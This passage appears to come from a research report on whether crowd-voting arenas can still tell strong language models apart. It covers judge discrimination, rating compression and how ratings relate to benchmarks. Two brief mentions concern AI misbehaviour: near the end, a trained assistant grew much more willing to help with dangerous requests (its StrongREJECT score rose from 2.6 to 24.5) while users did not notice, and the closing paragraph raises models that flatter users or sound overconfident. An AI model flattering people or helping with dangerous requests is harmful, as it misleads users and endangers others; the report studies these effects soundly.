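Small margins also tend to persist as votes accumulate. Lee compared each pair's margin after 50 votes with its final margin and found a rank correlation of 0.93. If small margins were mostly noise from small samples, the correlation would be much lower.

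### Changing the prompts

If easy prompts explain the small gaps, harder ones should widen them. Arena's ratings for harder prompts don't show this at the top, although the margins are wide. The gaps are larger in Arena's ratings for conversations with several turns:

| Votes | Leader's advantage over tenth place |
|---|---|
| All text prompts | 29 ± 11 points |
| Harder prompts | 24 ± 20 points |
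| Conversations with several turns | 59 ± 26 points |

Voters may find it easier to tell models apart after seeing more of their work. However, the leader's rating for longer conversations is based on only 605 votes, and users decide whether to continue a conversation. The difference between 59 and 29 points is also about as large as its margin of error. On software prompts, Arena rates the top two models one point apart.

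Harder prompts are an imperfect test because they can reduce the number of tasks that both models complete, which should widen the gap, but can also produce answers that fewer voters can check. The best prompts are hard to answer but have answers that are easy to check, such as a request for a program that the voter can run. Lee found that 41% of comparisons on BigCodeArena, a platform that runs the code for its users, were still within 10 percentage points of an even split. Close results can therefore occur even when voters get feedback, but their share depends on which models the platform compared.

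Lee also argues, on weak evidence, that MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, separates models better than Arena does. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench, at 28.5 points against 32.1 on Arena, though the two samples contained different pairs of models. Lee's other evidence is that results vary 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. But an Arena prompt almost always gets a single vote, so its win rate is either 0% or 100%, and all the random variation in votes counts as variation between prompts.

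In the 128,287 Arena comparisons from Frick and colleagues, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. This makes it hard to tell difficult prompts from voters who are insensitive to differences between answers. A close result on a group of prompts could come from the prompts, the people who typed them, or the models that happened to answer. Giving the same answers to several judges would remove this ambiguity.

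### Judges with different discrimination

A small change to the Bradley–Terry model allows some judges to be more sensitive than others. In Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, each judge has a discrimination parameter γ:

log-odds that a judge prefers A to B = γ × (s(A) − s(B)).

A judge with high discrimination (γ) usually picks the stronger model even when the two models are close in strength, while a judge with a γ near zero is close to guessing. The method estimates each model's strength and each judge's γ together, using only the votes.

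The researchers tested it on a panel of eight language-model judges. The estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, a factor of 76. The table applies four of them to a pair of models whose strengths differ by 0.3:

| Judge | γ | Share for the stronger model | Rating gap from this judge's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 3.511 | 74.1% | 183 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.419 | 60.5% | 74 points |
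| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.447 | 53.3% | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.046 | 50.3% | 2 points |

If voters have trouble telling strong models apart, the 23-point gap between first and sixth place on Arena could reflect a large difference in ability.

Taking discrimination into account can also improve a ranking. On this panel of six weaker and two stronger judges, it raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers used that same method on their full dataset to produce the reference.

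A high γ means that a judge's votes consistently follow the ranking that best fits the whole panel, which doesn't prove that the judge is right. If every judge on the panel liked long answers, the judge who rewarded length most reliably could get the highest γ.

### Why one crowd cannot reveal its own discrimination

γ affects the votes only through its product with the gap between the models' strengths, as the attention multiplier does in Xing's model. Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that the votes therefore do not determine the scale or zero point of the strengths. They fix both by convention, requiring the strengths to add up to zero and the γ values to multiply to one.

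Under this convention, the spread of the ratings depends on who is on the panel. If the judge with a γ of 0.046 were removed, the other seven γ values would multiply to about 22. To bring the product back to one, the program would divide each γ by 1.55 and multiply every strength by 1.55. The models would then appear 55% further apart, even though the remaining judges' votes were unchanged.

A judge's sensitivity, γ, can't be estimated when there is only one judge. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which develops a similar method for panels of language-model judges, points out that the ratings then absorb γ. An arena that pools all its votes in effect has a single judge, so its ratings can't distinguish voters who are half as sensitive from models that are half as far apart.

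The problem is worse if discrimination falls only for strong models, as Goedecke's argument suggests. Suppose four models are each 1 logit apart, but voters increasingly fail to notice the improvements:

| Model | Real strength | Strength as voters perceive it | Rating lead over the model above it in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | – |
| Q | 1 | 0.8 | 139 points |
| R | 2 | 1.2 | 69 points |
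| S | 3 | 1.3 | 17 points |

If the votes follow the perceived strengths, they fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and pass every test of additivity. On the leaderboard, each of the three models would lead the previous one by a smaller margin, even though each real improvement was worth 174 points.

Having experts judge the same answers could expose the problem. If the experts were equally sensitive at every level, the gaps in their ratings would be 1.25 times as large as the crowd's between P and Q, 2.5 times between Q and R, and 10 times between R and S. This rising ratio would mean that the crowd had particular trouble with strong models, whereas a constant ratio would mean that it was less sensitive overall.

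Estimating γ for individual voters would require many votes from each person, but Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. Estimating discrimination for groups, such as programmers judging code, would be more realistic.

### What experts can separate

Experts can separate frontier models clearly when they have enough time and difficult questions. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, such as decisions involving a German works council. Two experts graded every answer from six models without knowing which model wrote it. They scored its general quality, checked it against a list of requirements and ranked all six answers by preference. An answer counted as a solution if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the requirements.

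| Model | Questions solved | Average preference rank | Share of pairwise matchups won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 2.13 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 2.85 | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.24 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.73 | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 4.18 | 36% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 4.87 | 23% |

The last column follows from the average ranks, since a model that ranks second of six beats four of its five opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit to these shares puts Fable 5 roughly 105 points above GPT-5.5 and 380 above Mistral Large. The 380-point gap is far larger than the 34 points that cover Arena's top 15, but Fable 5 is the only model compared here that is in that group, so the difference is weak evidence of how voters and experts would differ on the same models.

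Individual experts often disagreed. Kendall's τ between two experts' preference rankings was 0.34. If there are no ties, this means they ordered about 67% of pairs of answers the same way, compared with 50% for random rankings. They agreed somewhat more on the checklists (0.43). Even so, about 100 questions were enough to separate every model's quality score from the next one in the ranking. This takes fewer judgements than an arena would need to detect a small gap, but much more work. One expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question, so 100 questions with two experts each would take around 1,000 hours.

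The study also included a version of the planted-answer test. For 33 questions, the author wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blindly alongside the models' answers. They ranked it first 74% of the time, and it met the standard for a solution 92.4% of the time. The author had also written the checklist, which gave the human answers an advantage on it. The preference ranking is more informative, although experts may share professional habits that make a colleague's answer easy to recognise.

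*EuroExec* differs from Arena in both its judges and its prompts, so it can't show which difference produced the larger gaps. Arnal and colleagues also selected for difficulty by requiring question writers to rewrite a question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the requirements on average, which took about 30 attempts per question. The researchers work for the company Sovrano AI.

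The results are similar for research proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists cast more than 6,000 votes on proposals from 14 language models and several research agents. Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality. But when the researchers refitted the ratings using random halves of the experts, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on all the experts.

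Voters can disagree often and still produce a stable ranking. If each voter had a 68% chance of choosing the better system, two voters would agree 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), but the better system would lead by about 130 rating points. The experts did see large differences between some systems. The same DeepSeek model was rated 177 points higher when it worked within an agent called AI-Researcher, which corresponds to an expected 73% of the votes against the plain model.

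The study also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement figures need some caution because this alpha is hard to reconcile with 56.8% agreement, unless it gives partial credit when one expert names a winner and another calls a tie. A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the experts are right, since a shared preference for confident or detailed proposals would produce one too.

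People evidently disagreed about answers to open-ended questions even before models became too strong for them to judge. In a small study, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had four computer science students judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. When the students compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, their agreement ranged from no better than chance on the quality of the thesis to 0.20 on writing style, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was just as low for some other pairs of models, whatever the difference in strength.

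Giving judges a reference answer doesn't necessarily let them tell strong models apart. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert-validated answers. Claude and Gemini scored well ahead of the other eight, which included ChatGPT and Llama. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small rather than just undetected, showed that every pair among those eight differed by less than 5 percentage points.

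But those eight models had average ratings of only 1.8 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for a worse answer to score lower. The raters also measured closeness to one reference answer, so a correct answer that took another approach could score badly. Models can therefore look equal because of the scale, even if the raters and the statistics are sound.

None of these studies compares experts with a crowd on the same answers from the strongest models. Chiang and colleagues did compare crowd votes with expert judgements and found good agreement, but their study dates from early 2024, before any of the models in *EuroExec* existed.

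### Do voters still notice progress?

The leaderboard contradicts the strongest version of Goedecke's claim, that votes can't track improvements beyond GPT-4. On 22 November 2026, the original GPT-4 ranked 307th, below the small model Granite 4.1 8B, which scored 1,305. The leader was therefore at least 222 points above GPT-4 and would be expected to win at least 78% of the votes between them. This estimate relies on long chains of matchups, but voters who couldn't see any difference wouldn't produce such a large gap.

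Successive versions of Claude Opus show where progress in the ratings may have stalled:

| Model | Rank on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 268 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |

Voters preferred each new version up to Opus 4.6, but they rated 4.7 at 1,494, two points below 4.6. Voters may have stopped noticing improvements at that point. Anthropic may also have improved abilities that Arena's users rarely test, or the new version may have been no better at ordinary chat.

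Votes between models that are near-copies of each other are further evidence that voters can detect small differences. Bakshi and colleagues found that these votes are more one-sided than the models' ratings imply. But most of their data predate September 2024, and a consistent preference between near-copies could come from either style or quality. The finding shows that voters are not simply guessing, but it does not show that they can recognise which of two expert-level answers is correct.

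Goedecke also argues that people who are only comparing answers may prefer a long and friendly one, while people trying to debug a program will keep using the model that gets it working. On this view, the same person could be a poor judge in an arena and a good one at work, even if voters haven't reached the limit of their ability to tell models apart. An arena could test this by asking users to vote again after trying out the answers.

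### Does a narrowing rating gap mean that models are converging?

The rating gap between two models can narrow because the weaker model is catching up or because voters respond less to the difference in ability. Suppose model A leads model B by 1 logit in real ability and the voters' discrimination, which measures how strongly their votes respond to that lead, is 0.8. The rating gap is then 139 points. If A's real lead doubles to 2 logits while discrimination falls to 0.3, the rating gap shrinks to 104 points, and the models appear to be converging even though A's lead has grown.

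The Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, is an outside measure that can reveal such a mismatch. Epoch AI's *Models* lists a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is not in the top ten, so its score should be no higher than the tenth-place score of 158. That is a difference of at least 6 points. For comparison, the scores of OpenAI's releases rose 7 points between March and September 2026, from 159 to 166.

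On Arena, Fable 5.1 is rated 1,502 and Opus 4.6, in its high setting, is rated 1,503. The benchmarks show a difference between them equal to about five months of progress at OpenAI, but the votes show none. This is evidence that models with equal ratings can differ in capability. It doesn't show that voters failed to recognise better answers, because the benchmarks contain many hard tasks and Arena's users may have asked for things that both models already did well.

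Other evidence does suggest closer competition between companies. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. But the current top ten still spans 8 points on the index, so shorter leads don't mean that the models are equal.

An arena could repeat the planted-answer test every year, with mistakes from the newest models, to learn whether the leading models are becoming more similar in ability or voters are getting worse at telling them apart. If the leading ratings drew closer while voters remained equally good at spotting mistakes, the gap between the models on users' tasks would probably be shrinking. If voters missed more mistakes each year, that decline would explain at least some of the narrowing in ratings.

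## Do preference ratings still track measured task success?

Arena ratings and benchmark scores still rank language models in roughly the same order when the models differ widely in ability, but they agree much less about models of similar ability. Most published comparisons report correlations, which can't show whether a given rating gap reflects the same difference in task success at the top of a leaderboard as at the bottom.

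### Published correlations

In 2024, Arena ratings appeared to agree closely with benchmark scores. *Project MPG* (2024) found a correlation of 0.77 between Arena scores and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *LiveBench* (2024) found a correlation of 0.91 between Arena scores and scores on its own mix of tasks. There were some exceptions, such as the Gemini 1.5 models, which did better with voters than on the benchmark, perhaps because people liked the style of their answers. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) combined a set of benchmarks into one score per model. That score explained 74% of the variation in Arena ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.86.

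The agreement depends on the kind of task. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding common patterns in scores, to group benchmark tasks into skills. It then compares each skill with Arena ratings:

| Skill | Rank correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Questions about specific domains | 0.65 |
| Understanding long documents | 0.42 |
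| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 |
| Following instructions | 0.25 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

The paper attributes the negative value to voters finding formal, neutral answers less helpful. Scoring problems could also contribute, because a chat model may give a correct answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. In *RSI Arena*, the assistant that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress between rounds, mostly for this reason. Results for a single benchmark can also differ between studies. The skills study found a correlation close to zero for MMLU, while *Project MPG* found 0.77.

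Some of the highest correlations come from benchmarks that themselves measure preference. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between human ratings and WildBench, a chat benchmark scored by a language model, while competition mathematics scores did not track the ratings. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests how well a language model predicts another judge's preferences. Combined with IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can check, the benchmark reached a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena over 23 models. Such benchmarks are an easy way to predict Arena's ranking, but their correlation with it is weak evidence that the ranking reflects task success.

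Benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. In a set of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. The correlations of 0.73 in *RSI Arena* and 0.72 between Compar:IA's raw ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index are similar to those between benchmarks, although each figure comes from a different set of models.

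Individual models can still rank very differently on preference and on measured task success. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that on 27 July 2026, Compar:IA's leaderboard had Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5th place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15th, or 12th and 27th with style control. On the Epoch index, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model that voters ranked higher was behind the other by about a year of progress.

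### Why agreement is weaker among similar models

The correlation between ratings and task ability depends on how widely the models differ in ability. Suppose a model's rating equals its task ability, measured in rating points, plus an independent effect of voters' taste with a standard deviation of 60 points. If abilities in a large pool have a standard deviation of 200 points, ratings and abilities correlate at 0.96. Among the ten best models, abilities might have a standard deviation of only 15 points. The correlation then falls to 0.24, even though the effect of taste is no larger. Statisticians call this restriction of range. With only ten models, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 by chance when the true correlation is 0.24.

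*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) compared language-model judges' rankings with human ratings for the 20 models that had the most battles in an Arena dataset. Seven judges had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.78. The researchers say these are lower than in earlier studies because the models were stronger and closer in ability. The intervals were also very wide, such as 0.28 to 0.87 for one judge.

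A few very strong or very weak models can produce a high correlation between two sets of scores even if the two sets rank the other models differently. This may have happened in *Project MPG*, whose benchmark correlated at 0.92 with Arena scores but only 0.69 with Arena ranks.

Between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, changes in benchmark results had no clear relation to changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19). Restriction of range may also explain this result. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 percentage points, so many of the changes could be noise. With ten assistants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

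The correlation doesn't always fall as models get stronger. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between Arena ratings and scores on medical multiple-choice tests, and it was stronger for larger models. But the study compared only small and medium-sized models, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones. The larger models may also have differed more from one another, which could explain the stronger correlation.

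### Steady progress that looks like a slowdown

Even a very high correlation is compatible with severe compression. Imagine five successive models whose log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that each is 174 points better than the one before. A perfect judge compares each model with its predecessor, and the rating program counts ties as half wins:

| Log-odds of success | Success rate | Rating gain over predecessor |
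|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 82 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 52 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 25 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10 points |

When a tie counts as half a win, the rating gain depends on the difference in percentage points, which gets smaller at every step. Progress therefore appears to slow to an eighth of its initial pace, although the models improve by the same amount in log-odds each time. The ratings still put all five models in the right order, and their correlation with the true log-odds is 0.94, higher than the 0.91 between LiveBench and Arena.

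If the program dropped ties, each step would be 174 points again, unless voters missed more mistakes as models improved.

### Do harder prompts restore the gaps?

Users don't have to keep asking the same things. As models improve, people may bring harder tasks, which would widen the gaps again. The next table shows the rating gains in the same example if the prompts get harder with each new model:

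| Models compared (log-odds on the original tasks) | Fixed prompts | Prompts half a logit harder each time | Prompts one logit harder each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 and 1 | 52 | 69 | 82 |
| 3 and 2 | 25 | 52 | 82 |
| 4 and 3 | 10 | 37 | 82 |

If prompts get harder as fast as models improve, progress looks steady, although each improvement still appears less than half as large as it is. But the ratings then measure success on a changing set of tasks. In the last column, each new model completes 73% of the prompts of its time, and its predecessor completes 50% of the same prompts. The ratings don't measure how many of last year's tasks either model could complete.

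The harder prompts also change the rating gaps between older models. By the time the fifth model appears, the first two complete only 4.7% and 11.9% of the prompts. New votes comparing these two would put their ratings 25 points apart instead of 82, so a leaderboard that pools votes from all periods would mix two different gaps for the same pair.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Its index links old and new benchmarks through the models that have results on both. An arena could link its old and new ratings in a similar way by continuing to show a fixed sample of old prompts alongside the new ones.

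### A test for growing compression

The way to tell a mere difference in units from growing compression is to compare the sizes of gaps. For each pair of models with both a rating and a success rate, convert both gaps to logits and fit a line:

rating gap = slope × gap in task-success log-odds.

The fit should be separate for pairs of weak models and pairs of strong ones. For example:

| Slope for weak pairs | Slope for strong pairs | What it would mean |
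|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The two scales match |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Ratings use a different unit, which one correction factor can fix |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Compression grows as models improve |

In the example with fixed prompts, the slope falls from 0.47 at the first step to 0.06 at the last.

No published study appears to have run this test. Pimpale and colleagues came closest when they predicted benchmark scores from Arena ratings. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which is equivalent to making a model's log-odds of success a linear function of its rating. They included all available models in the fit because they expected the relationship to be the same for the best ones, which is the assumption that needs testing.

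They also fitted the curve to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. If compression had grown, the newer models would have scored consistently higher than their ratings predicted. The typical error can't show whether this happened, because it measures the size of the errors but not their direction. Most of the models also predate the shift to reasoning models, which spend more computation on each answer.

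The *EuroExec* study, whose business experts both graded and ranked six models' answers, allows a small demonstration. The table converts the solution rates and preference ranks to rating points:

| Pair | Gap in solution rate | Gap in preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | 163 | 155 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Mistral Large | 85 | 160 | 1.9 |
| Fable 5 over Mistral Large | 307 | 380 | 1.2 |

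The first row covers the three strongest models and the second the three weakest. The ratio is lower for the strong models, as expected if compression is growing, but six models are far too few to establish that it is. The 85-point gap alone has a margin of error of nearly 60 points if the models' successes are independent. The solution rate also isn't an independent check on the experts' preferences, because their judgements determined both columns.

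A larger test could still mislead, because noise in benchmark scores lowers the fitted slope, especially for closely matched models. With 100 questions and success rates near 90%, the measured gap between two models has a standard error of about 0.47 logits. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a true slope of 1 would be estimated as 0.53. Among weaker models with success rates near 50% and true gaps three times as large, it would be estimated as 0.97. The difference between these estimates would look like growing compression even though there was none. With 2,000 questions, the estimate for the strong models would rise to 0.96.

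Epoch AI explains that benchmarks differ in both difficulty and slope, so the same improvement in ability can raise the log-odds of success more on one than on another. If researchers used an easy benchmark for weak models and a hard one for strong models, the fitted slope could change even if voters were equally sensitive throughout. To avoid this, they would first have to put all the scores on one scale, for example with the two-parameter extension of the Rasch model, which estimates each benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty.

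The ratings and scores must also come from the same model versions at the same settings. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini scored 19% on private FrontierMath problems at its medium setting, while GPT-5 nano scored 8% at its high setting. That gap is 172 points on the Elo scale, but comparing it with a rating gap would require votes on the models at those settings.

### Ratings without a judge

Some of the problems with ratings remain even when nobody judges the answers. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had eight language models write programs that played each other in six games. A tournament lasted 15 rounds, and the models could revise their programs before each round. The rules of the game determined the winner. Each pair played ten tournaments per game, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. The table shows four of the models:

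| Model | Core War | Poker | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 1248 | 1389 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 1599 | 1360 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 1429 | 1200 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 929 | 945 | 952 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 442 points in Core War but trails it by 351 in poker. Which model ranks higher overall therefore depends on which games the researchers included, just as an Arena rating depends on the prompts users submit.

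Pooling the games also shrinks the gaps between models' ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen3 Coder by an average of 514 points in the six separate sets of ratings, but by 437 in the pooled ratings. Gaps also shrink when an arena pools voters who disagree.

The size of a rating gap also depends on whether each round or each tournament counts as a contest. If rounds were independent, a model that won 55% of them against an opponent would win 65% of 15-round tournaments. It would lead by 35 points if each round counted as a contest and by 110 if each tournament did. In *CodeClash*, however, the rounds were far from independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. It won 69.9% of its tournaments, close to its share of rounds.

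Yang and colleagues also tested models against a ladder of programs written by people. A model had to beat each program to reach the next, stronger one. Because the opponents are the same for every model, progress on the ladder is closer to a measure of task success:

| Model | Core War rating against other models | Highest step on the Core War ladder (of 264) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 |
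| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models, but of these four it climbed the ladder furthest. The researchers describe the ladder results as broadly consistent with the main ranking, but for these four models the two orders are nearly reversed, as they are in RobotRumble, the other game with a ladder. One reason may be that the ladder counts each model's best of five attempts, which favours models with variable results. A program can also do well against human opponents and badly against the programs other models write. Either way, ratings can diverge from success on fixed tasks without any voter error.

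### What task success leaves out

Task success is also an incomplete measure of a model's value to its users. Two programs may pass all of a benchmark's tests and get the same score even though one is much easier to understand. If voters prefer the clearer program, the rating gap reflects a real difference between the models.

Huang and colleagues argue that the ultimate test of an assistant is whether its users prefer it. In the first round of their study, the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra closed a median of 76% of the benchmark gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. Yet the two assistants' ratings from voters were almost the same after style control, at 1,094 and 1,095. Voters may have overlooked the remaining advantage of NVIDIA's assistant, or the benchmarks may have tested abilities that the voters' conversations didn't need.

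Pimpale and colleagues used preference ratings partly because almost every publicly available frontier model has one, whereas benchmark results are often missing. Ratings also have no ceiling, while a benchmark stops separating models once they all score near 100%. But the gaps between models' ratings can still shrink to almost nothing if the prompts become too easy, as the example with half-win ties shows.

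Preference ratings can also miss important changes in a model's behavior. Between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, the MiniMax-trained assistant's harmful-help score on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to dangerous requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Users who ask ordinary questions would be unlikely to notice this change.

Arenas could make their ratings more informative by publishing how far each model's rating lies above or below what its task success predicts. A large positive difference would mean people like the model more than its task results explain. Its answers might be clearer or more complete, but they might also flatter users or sound too confident. Asking voters why they preferred an answer would help distinguish these explanations.
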